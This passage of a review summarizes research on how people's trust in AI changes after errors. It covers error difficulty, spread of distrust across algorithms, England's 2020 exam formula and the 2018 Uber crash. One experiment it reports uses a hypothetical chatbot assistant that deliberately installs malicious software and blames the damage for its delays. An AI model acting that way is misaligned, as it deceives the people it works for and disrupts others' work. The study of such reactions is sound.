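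Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, found a similar pattern with simpler software. Their 225 participants judged fictional programs that sorted customers' sentences by whether they were about a laptop or a jacket. Three of the programs were 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), one on difficult sentences and one on sentences that nobody could classify. People thought the program with the easy mistakes was the least accurate of the three. They may have failed to notice the other programs' errors, as Papenmeier and colleagues expected. Unnoticed errors can't explain the mathematics results, because Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether each answer was right.

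### Projection can also create too much trust

Someone who treats ability as a single quantity will tend to conclude that an AI is either better than people at everything or worse at everything. Dreyfuss and Raux show that under full projection, using AI for only some tasks is never a stable choice. A manager who sees the AI beat people at hard problems infers that its ability is high and gives it the easy ones too. If the AI does badly, the manager stops using it altogether and never sees the evidence that might change that decision.

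They tested this with 117 people, who each made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI and saw how their choice performed after each one. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the high-school problems. For half of the participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other half, it was a "black box" described in neutral language.

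At the end, everyone chose who would solve ten more problems of each type. With Morgan, 34% handed everything to the AI and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% with the black box. Over-adoption, meaning handing over everything, reduced scores by an average of 1.2 correct answers out of 20, whereas refusing the AI entirely would have reduced them by 4.3.

The neutral presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for this. An earlier round with 309 people found the same reduction in over-adoption, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so in the second round they labelled the problems by school level. Only this second, smaller round showed a benefit to people's final decisions.

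Overtrust of this kind can do more harm as models improve. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalize from a model's right and wrong answers, across 79 kinds of task. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their strengths led people to trust them in areas where they were unreliable.

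People don't apply their judgment of an AI on one task to every other task, though. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, Vafa and colleagues found that participants generalized from mathematics to physics but not from mathematics to literature. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) followed 20 students who used an AI agent for five tasks. They trusted it least when it drafted emails and most when it made recommendations, which they could ignore. They also wanted far more control over the emails. These differences may have had little to do with the agent's ability, since a bad email can't be taken back.

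### Useless answers that differ only in how odd they are

Ordinary questions lack the right answers and clear scale of difficulty that mathematics problems have, so Dreyfuss and Raux used a different measure of how human an error looks. They studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that matches each question to a stock of human-approved answers. When Dewey fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misheard the question that way. Advice on brands of baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

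Dreyfuss and Raux selected five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but one answer was more reasonable than the other. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful conversations followed by two failures. Half of the participants saw two reasonable failures, and the other half saw two unreasonable ones.

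| | Reasonable failures | Unreasonable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Confidence in Dewey's next answer fell 80% more after the unreasonable failures, and stated trust fell 75% more. The figures for later use are notable because few experiments on trust report any, but they represent about 15 people versus six.

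Dewey's answers were mostly useful. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that its odd failures did not indicate lower reliability than its reasonable ones did, because Dewey judges similarity between texts differently than a person does. They infer this from how Dewey works and did not check whether odd failures were associated with more failures elsewhere.

This experiment comes closest to the way publicized failures spread, because participants read other people's conversations, much as they might see a screenshot online. Unlike most readers of screenshots, they also saw three good answers, but the odd errors still damaged trust more than other errors did.

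In *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux told Zaino (2025) that developers might train models to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most, instead of only maximizing answer quality. Such training could make a system's failures easier for users to anticipate. It could also raise trust in the system without reducing how often it is wrong.

### A larger experiment without the expected effect

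In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) preregistered the prediction that errors on easy tasks would reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, from simple chains of boxes to larger diagrams with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

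Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, and who doesn't mind risk, should bid $0.30.

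Participants bid an average of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. At face value, these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although the tool had just succeeded on 90%, 70% and 50% of its diagrams. Participants may have bid low because they disliked risk or doubted their own ability to write the instructions the tool needed. Still, the implied success rates differed by only 12 points between one error and five, while the observed rates differed by 40. By this measure, people reacted too little to the number of errors.

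The kind of error made no statistically significant difference to bids, which averaged $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones.

This conflicts with the mathematics experiment less than it seems to. A five-percentage-point fall in expected success would lower a bid for $0.50 by only 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of about five cents, and the uncertainty around their result is wide enough to include a difference of two or three cents. They can rule out a large penalty for easy errors in this setting, but not one as small as the penalty Dreyfuss and Raux found.

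The experiments also gave participants different information. Those who saw ChatGPT fail a single mathematics problem still had to guess how often it failed. Those in the diagram experiment saw ten attempts in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, so they knew the error rate, could see whether the tool failed on small or large diagrams, and had little need to infer its general ability. The difference in difficulty between easy and hard tasks was probably also smaller in the diagram experiment. In the mathematics experiment, about 9% of people failed the typical easy problem and 77% failed the typical hard one, whereas even the "hard" diagrams had at most seven boxes.

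Anthis and colleagues explain their result by separating two properties of a tool's pattern of success and failure. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user feels about what the tool can do. A pocket calculator is unlike a person, but people know what it can do, so they rely on it readily. On this account, an odd error reduces reliance mainly when it leaves people unsure what else might go wrong. The diagram errors were odd but easy to learn. Anthis and colleagues devised this explanation after seeing a surprising result, and it has not yet been tested. They suggest testing it with errors that are hard to predict, such as failures triggered by unusual characters in a label.

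If it is right, a news story is close to the worst case, because it shows a strange error without letting readers learn the pattern. Two other results fit this view. On a general questionnaire about how useful AI is, easy errors did lower scores more than hard ones. And among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. People who follow the subject may have already learned to expect odd failures. But Anthis and colleagues found the difference in bids in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

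### Severe errors and late errors

Trust also depends on how much harm an error could do and where it falls in a series. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine they were screening images for a military unit or for a social media site used by children. Participants saw an AI classify 14 images, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. In most groups the AI made one mistake, always a false alarm. The mistake was mild or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point.

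Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Another, who saw the mistake first, described the tool going from bad to "surprisingly really good" as it gave more correct answers.

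Every system that erred was right 13 times out of 14. It is still reasonable to rely less on a system whose errors are more severe, because the same failure rate then does more harm. It is harder to justify trusting a system less because its error came late. A late error might mean the system is deteriorating, but one mistake in 14 is weak evidence of that. A more likely explanation is that people give more weight to what they saw last, and participants rated their trust immediately after the final image.

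The evidence for a combined effect of severity and timing is weaker than the evidence for their separate effects. The combined effect was no longer statistically significant when Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistake. They found significant differences between individual groups only in the military scenario, but with 16 groups of about 23 people each, they could easily have missed a real effect in the social media scenario. The experiment also did not test missed dangers, which people may judge differently from false alarms.

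People who follow an AI system only through the news always see the severe error last, without the later successes that softened the impression for some of Freel and colleagues' participants.

### Recovery after confident errors

Even people who see an AI's later successes can be slow to trust it again. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, they saw the system's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. The questions were about made-up facts, so nobody could look up the answers.

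The system's stated confidence was normally a good guide to whether its answer was right. Right answers came with 45% to 85% confidence and wrong ones with 20% to 55%. For some participants, though, the system got all of questions 11 to 15 wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions.

Participants bet about 7 cents on average if they never saw the confident errors, and about 5 cents if they did. Right answers given with very low confidence reduced trust less. In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors.

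| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. This agrees with the river-level experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, in which use of an algorithm's advice grew again after one severe early mistake. Three or more errors lowered bets, which had barely recovered more than 25 normal questions later. Nine errors lowered bets no more than five did.

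Participants recovered their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones sooner than their willingness to bet. After five errors, they eventually judged 90% of the answers correctly, almost as many as the group that had seen none, but they still bet about a fifth less. Wins and losses were equal in size, so anyone more likely to be right than wrong would have earned most, on average, by betting the full 10 cents every time. Betting less reduced average winnings in the first experiment from 5.2 to about 4 cents per question. But even participants who had seen no confident errors bet less than 7 cents, so a bet reflects willingness to take risks as well as trust, and can't be read as a participant's estimate of the chance of being right.

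The slow recovery was observed within sessions that averaged under seven minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people who use a system only occasionally may feel less strongly by the time they return to it. Five confident errors in a row is also an unusually harsh test, and participants could not know that the fault had ended.

Confident errors in one subject also reduced trust in the other. When the system made them only in mathematics questions or only in trivia questions, bets on the affected subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents, more than half as much.

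## Whether one system's failure lowers trust in other AI and in the institution using it

When the system in the betting game failed at mathematics, people also trusted it less on trivia. Newspaper readers can extend their distrust beyond the system that failed. Someone who learns that an algorithm in Arkansas wrongly cut a disabled woman's care might come to doubt the state government that bought it, the algorithm in Kentucky, or AI in general.

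In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants to test how far doubt spreads from one algorithm to another. They found that people generalize an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalize a person's failure to other people, and named this effect algorithmic transference.

### From one state's algorithm to another's

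The first study used a real case from Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to recalculate the home care hours that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received under a state disability programme. Her hours fell from 56 to 32 a week, without explanation or a chance to object. Longoni and colleagues had 205 people read a short news article about her, replacing the algorithm with "a person" for half of them. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) employed by Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

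Other studies used the same design with different stories, most of them about government benefits.

| What went wrong in the story | Participants | Next algorithm will err | Next person will err | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care hours | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.48 |
| Social security payments | 300, nationally representative | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.51 |
| False accusations of benefit fraud | 202 with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.52 |
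| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.67 |
| Family benefits | 201 parents or expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 1.00 |
| Police monitoring for child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.97 |

The gaps are consistent but not huge. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version of the care-hours story would be more pessimistic than a randomly chosen reader of the human version about 60% of the time. For the police story, the figure is about 76%.

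A serious limitation of the design is that everyone read about a failure, so no group shows what people expected of algorithms or officials beforehand. The ratings can't show how much a story changed anyone's mind. Participants may have thought from the start that algorithms were worse at this kind of work. They may also have reasoned that an algorithm handles far more cases than one official and is more likely to get some wrong. To give everyone the same starting point, Longoni and colleagues told both groups in several studies that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate. The gap remained, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

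### Why the doubt spreads

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to social categorization, the habit of sorting others into groups we belong to and groups we don't. People tend to see outside groups as more uniform than their own. If they treat algorithms as an outside group, they will see one bad algorithm as more typical of other algorithms than one bad official is of other officials.

In the unemployment benefits study, participants rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing such work were to each other. Algorithms averaged 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46. In a statistical analysis, this difference in perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap. The result is suggestive, but participants gave these ratings after predicting the second failure, so some may have chosen ratings to justify their predictions.

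A further experiment with 403 people is more convincing because it changed perceived similarity directly. Half of the participants read a note saying that different states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. Without the note, participants rated the second algorithm's likelihood of error at 5.28 and the second person's at 4.39. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Longoni and colleagues argue that a general dislike of algorithms would have persisted despite the note. This seems right, although the note came close to telling participants what to conclude by saying that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one homogeneous group.

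Human oversight also removed the effect. When the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, its rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30, slightly below the 4.60 for a person working alone. A simpler explanation is that people may expect fewer errors from any algorithm that someone checks, whether or not they have just read about another one failing.

Scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge did not predict the size of the effect, and people with a technology background showed it too. But the effect was larger among people who scored high on discomfort with new technology, and it was not reliable among those who scored low.

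Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, found in four more experiments that people generalized more from AI errors than from human errors, but they emphasize a different cause. Their participants saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, since a fault that people don't expect a machine to correct will also seem more likely to appear in other machines.

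Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) report in *One Bad Apple* that seeing one algorithm perform badly made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

### One AI's wrongdoing and the reputation of all AIs

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) asked a similar question about morality. Their experiments included a comparison group that read about no wrongdoing, which let them measure how much reading about a bad act changed people's views.

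In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely chatbot assistants (or human assistants) in general were to do various immoral things.

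The second experiment, with 684 people, differed from the first in three ways. The assistant had a name, Ezal. Participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants, and everyone rated both groups. The table gives the ratings for the assistant's own group.

| Group rated for immorality | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
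| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

Chatbots lost somewhat more reputation than human assistants, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). The double standard appeared only in the second experiment, where one AI's sabotage damaged the reputation of AIs in general but one human's sabotage did not change the reputation of humanity. The difference between the two reactions accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. After the AI's sabotage, people also expected AIs to behave less well and thought they deserved less moral concern, while views of humans did not change significantly.

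"Double standard" is a strong term for this result. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general (3.61 against 4.15). AIs lost more because they started with a better reputation. Everyone has also known or heard of many people, good and bad, so one dishonest person should hardly change their view of humans in general. Most people have much less experience of AI, so one case ought to count for more, as it did for the inexperienced user in the Beta model.

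Manoli and colleagues, like Longoni and colleagues, think people also see AIs as more alike, but they did not test this. Because they made three changes at once, they can't tell which one protected the human group. They also excluded roughly 18% of recruits, many of whom had wrongly identified the assistant as a human or an AI.

### When it is reasonable to generalize

How much a failure of system A should lower trust in system B depends on what they have in common. Let s be the chance that B shares whatever made A fail. If it does, the reader should think as badly of B as of A. If it doesn't, the story is no evidence about B at all. Combining the two possibilities gives

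belief that B is faulty = s × (belief that A is faulty, after the story) + (1 − s) × (belief that B is faulty, before the story)

Suppose a reader initially thinks each system has a 20% chance of having a serious fault, and the story raises that estimate to 80% for A. If both products run on the same model and s is 0.9, the reader's estimate for B should rise to 74%. If different contractors built them and s is 0.1, it should rise only to 26%. If they have nothing in common except being called "AI", it should stay at 20%.

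If a chatbot invents references, readers have good reason to distrust a writing assistant built on the same model, because it probably has the same flaw. They have almost no reason to distrust a program that looks for tumours in scans if another company built it with different methods and data. Another product from the chatbot's maker falls somewhere in between, because the failure may show that the company tests its products badly, even if they share little code.

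Flaws can also pass between related models in ways that reading the training data would not reveal. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that researchers found a "student" model could acquire a "teacher" model's traits, including a love of owls, from training that seemed unrelated to them. Fox News' *AI models can secretly infect each other* adds that GPT models could pass traits to other GPT models and Qwen models to other Qwen models, but apparently not across families. A model's family is therefore more useful for predicting whether it shares such a trait than the fact that it is AI.

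Models from different makers may still make similar mistakes. *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, a blog essay, describes a comparison of more than 350 models in which models that erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The best models agreed on wrong answers most often. Someone who sees one leading chatbot make a mistake therefore has some reason to expect the same mistake from a rival. Some people have more reason than others to generalize from one failure. A Stanford team studied people who deal with several systems, and Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes patterns in which different systems fail the same people. Someone whom one system has misjudged may be right to worry about the next, even if both are accurate on average.

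The state algorithms in the benefits studies had less in common. Longoni and colleagues point out that agencies either develop their systems in-house or buy them from various contractors, so similarity is unlikely. The news stories didn't mention this, so participants had to guess. When the researchers supplied this information, the second algorithm's rating fell by 0.64 points. Much of algorithmic transference may therefore be a reasonable inference from a false belief about how similar the systems are. If so, it should be easier to correct than a fixed prejudice against machines, but only if reports of failures identify who built the system and where else it is used.

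People also carry beliefs between tasks when they know they are using a single system. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three or four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, because one system's performance on different tasks may well be related. Some participants may also simply have been more optimistic throughout. Within each task, people revised their estimates only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, so someone who brings the wrong expectation to a new task may be slow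 to correct it.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled England's school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, needed another way to award GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, and A levels, the main qualification for university entry. Schools proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. These grades were generally much higher than normal exam results, so Ofqual used a statistical formula to bring them into line with earlier years.

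For A levels, the formula began with the grades a school's previous students had achieved in the subject. It adjusted this distribution if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned the grades in rank order. Suppose a school usually got 10% As, 30% Bs, 40% Cs and 20% Ds in chemistry, and had 20 typical candidates in 2020. The top two would get As, the next six Bs, the next eight Cs and the last four Ds. The student ranked third would get a B however good she was. In very small classes, where such statistics are unreliable, the school's proposed grades were used instead.

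When A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than schools had proposed. Strong students at schools with weak records could not get grades far above those of earlier students, and private schools benefited because they had more small classes. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula, and students received the higher of the school's grade and the formula's grade.

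The formula could keep the national distribution of grades close to that of earlier years while treating many students unfairly, so its reliability depends on whether one measures the overall distribution or individual grades. No one can calculate how many students it graded wrongly, because the exams were never held.

The grading system was a set of published statistical rules, unlike a chatbot, and people had chosen to rely on a school's past results. Yet protesters chanted against "the algorithm", and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades. The word "algorithm" may have mattered. In one study, Longoni and colleagues compared a failure blamed on an algorithm with the same failure blamed on a brand. Participants rated the likelihood of a similar failure by another algorithm at 5.14 and by another brand at 4.21. Blaming "the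 algorithm" may therefore spread suspicion to systems that had no part in the original decision.

Ofqual commissions a yearly survey of teachers, students, parents, employers, universities and the public, so this is one of the few publicized failures with comparable figures from before and after. The table combines answers from late 2019, published in Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS/A levels, GCSEs and Applied General qualifications in England* (2020), with answers from November and December 2020, published in *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021). The questions cover A levels together with AS levels, a smaller qualification.

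| Share agreeing that A levels... | Late 2019 | Late 2020, in general | Late 2020, about that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| are trusted | 82% | 82% | 29% |
| are well understood | 59% | 63% | 27% |
| maintain their standards | 49% | 50% | 20% |
| are good preparation for further study | 78% | 79% | 42% |

Trust in the 2020 grades was extremely low, but general trust in A levels fell only among young people, from 86% to 80%. The share of people who thought A-level marking was accurate rose from 42% to 49%.

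The stability is less impressive than it looks, because the survey included a reminder of the special arrangements in 2020 and an instruction to answer the general questions without thinking of any one year. The figures show that people could separate a bad year from the qualification when asked to, but not whether they did so unprompted.

The low figures for 2020 also don't isolate the formula's effect. By the time of the survey, the formula could raise a student's grade above the school's proposal but not lower it, and respondents may have distrusted the schools' generous grades as much as the statistics. Ofqual asked about qualifications, not about the regulator or algorithms. In 2019, 26% said they would be happy for AI to mark exams and 51% disagreed, but the 2020 results include no such question. These surveys therefore can't show that the episode, now a famous example of algorithmic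 failure, reduced trust in algorithms.

### Institutions that use AI

Citizens can decide whether to apply for help, though they often can't choose whether an algorithm or an official handles their case. In three studies by Longoni and colleagues, some participants read about an algorithm's failure and others about an official's. Those who read about the algorithm were less inclined to seek help from an agency that used an algorithm than the others were to seek it from an agency that used a person. The gaps ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. The studies measured stated intentions, and in the disability case both groups still leaned towards applying, on average, if they needed the money.

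The gap in trust was larger in the police study. Participants rated their trust in another police department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm to monitor for child abuse and 4.02 if it used a person. Greater expectation of error explained only about a quarter of this difference, and between 24% and 30% of the differences in willingness to apply. Most of the reluctance must have had other causes, and some of it probably existed before participants read about a failure.

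In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) asked separate samples of Americans between July 2020 and April 2021 how much they trusted the people in charge of various institutions "to do what is best for society". Some questions added that the institution used AI systems, but none mentioned a failure. The full survey, which also covered other tools, collected 18,758 responses on a scale from 1 to 7.

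| Institution | Trust, no tool mentioned | Trust if it uses AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.20 |

The published changes were calculated from unrounded averages. For police, mentioning AI moved the average from the trusting half of the scale to the distrusting half. Part of the gap in the child-abuse study was therefore probably a general dislike of police algorithms rather than a reaction to the reported failure, but the questions differ too much to say how large a part.

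By contrast, government agencies gained a little trust when they used AI, though they remained the least trusted of the four. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may distrust their government even more than they distrust AI. If AI alone doesn't reduce trust in government, the reluctance to apply for benefits is harder to explain as a general objection to AI in public services.

Training against implicit bias also reduced trust in companies, by 0.46 points, slightly more than AI did, and smartphone apps reduced it by 0.23. Some of AI's effect may therefore be a reaction to any unfamiliar or controversial practice. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and its questions were about leaders' intentions, which people can doubt even when they think the technology works perfectly.

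When a named person works with AI's help and fails, that person may take most of the blame. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who had AI support. When the technician failed, trust in the technician fell on all three measures, but trust in the AI and in the team did not change significantly. A consultancy that delivers fabricated references, or a news brand whose name appears on a garbled AI summary, may likewise take most of the blame.

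## The 2018 Tempe death and trust in self-driving cars since

Self-driving cars allow a better comparison of trust with reliability than England's 2020 grading formula does, because nobody can count the grades the formula got wrong. Pollsters began asking Americans about self-driving cars before one first killed a pedestrian, and crash reports now let researchers compare one company's cars with human drivers in the same cities.

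### The crash and its causes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed the road. According to Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018), this was the first known case of a driverless vehicle killing a pedestrian on a public road. "Driverless" is a little misleading, because a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

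The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, concluded in 2019 that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its test drivers. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

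Uber stopped its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. On 23 March, five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit a highway median in California and killed its driver. Tesla said that Autopilot had been on moments before the crash. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but needs a person to watch the road. Most surveys from that spring therefore measure a reaction to both crashes.

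### Opinion in the following weeks

*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports on an online survey about how pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users see automated vehicles. The survey opened about two weeks before the crash that killed Herzberg and closed on 30 April, six weeks after it, with responses from 1,409 American adults. General impressions of the technology, trust, acceptance and perceived safety all dropped significantly after the crash. The first three returned to their earlier levels after about a month, but perceived safety was still lower when the survey closed.

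The survey was unusually well timed for a study of a real incident, but it compared people who answered before the crash with different people who answered after it. Tapiro and colleagues accounted for age, gender, education, place of residence and usual means of transport, but they could not rule out that the crash changed who wanted to take a survey about self-driving cars. The period before the crash was also short, so the baseline is limited.

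In January 2018, the polling company Morning Consult asked roughly 2,200 adults how self-driving cars compared with human drivers. It repeated the question with a new sample of the same size between 29 March and 1 April.

| Self-driving cars are... | January 2018 | After the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| safer than human drivers | 33% | 27% |
| less safe than human drivers | 36% | 50% |

In the second poll, 60% of adults had seen, read or heard something about the Uber crash, and 40% about the Tesla one. If only those who had heard about the Uber crash changed their minds, the share of them calling the cars less safe must have risen about 23 points. That is a large reaction to news of one death, though the Tesla crash probably contributed.

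Reactions on Twitter looked more dramatic. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, used software to score the emotional tone of more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. The negative share rose from 14% to 46% among tweets about self-driving or autonomous technology, and from 19% to 30% among tweets that mentioned Uber.

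Most people who tweet about Uber are probably writing about taxi rides, which dilutes any reaction to the crash, so the tweets are weak evidence that people blamed the technology more than the company. Tone is also a poor measure of trust. "Self-driving car kills woman" is a negative sentence whatever its author thinks of self-driving cars, so some of the rise in negativity may only reflect people sharing the news.

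### The AAA surveys

AAA, the American motoring association, has surveyed attitudes to self-driving vehicles since 2016, so its figures give context for the 2018 reaction. Gajanan (2017), in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*, reported that 78% of respondents were afraid to ride in one, the same share as a year earlier. The next two figures come from Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*.

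| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Change or incident since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber and Tesla deaths |
| January 2019 | 71% | |
| 2021 | 54% | New survey method |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| January 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise crash |
| 2025 | 61% | |

The share of drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose by 10 percentage points between December 2017 and April 2018, too large a change to attribute to chance in samples of about a thousand. The rise was largest among millennials, who had been the least afraid. Their share went from 49% to 64%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). Yet fewer drivers were afraid just after Herzberg's death than in early 2017, because fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017. A change as large as the one after Tempe could therefore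 happen without a famous crash.

The surveys differ on how long the reaction lasted. Tapiro and colleagues found that trust recovered within about a month, whereas AAA found 71% still afraid to ride the following January and said that feelings had not rebounded. The questions may partly explain the difference. Fear of riding is closer to perceived safety than to a general impression of the technology, and perceived safety did not recover in Tapiro's survey either. Fear may also have been unusually low in December 2017. In that case, 71% may have been close to the normal level, and AAA's series would overstate how long the crash mattered.

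The drop in fear from 71% in 2019 to 54% in 2021 probably doesn't reflect a recovery in trust. AAA (2019) had interviewed people by telephone. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warned that its results could not be compared directly with earlier ones because the method had changed, and later surveys mostly used an online panel. In April 2018, 20% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 7% were unsure. In 2021, those shares were 14% and 32%, according to Albany CEO's *AAA* (2021). People may find it easier to choose "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer. The wording in AAA's releases also changed, from "too afraid" in 2018 to "afraid" in 2019.

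Fear of self-driving cars rose from 55% to 68% between 2022 and January 2023, the largest change since 2021. Puma (2023), in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*, quotes Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, who had not expected the increase but pointed to high-profile crashes in which drivers relied too much on existing technology. Those crashes involved ordinary cars with driver assistance, so if Brannon is right, fear of fully self-driving cars rose because of failures in a different product.

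The next notorious crash of a fully self-driving car came nine months later, in October 2023. A car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The taxi dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) says the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

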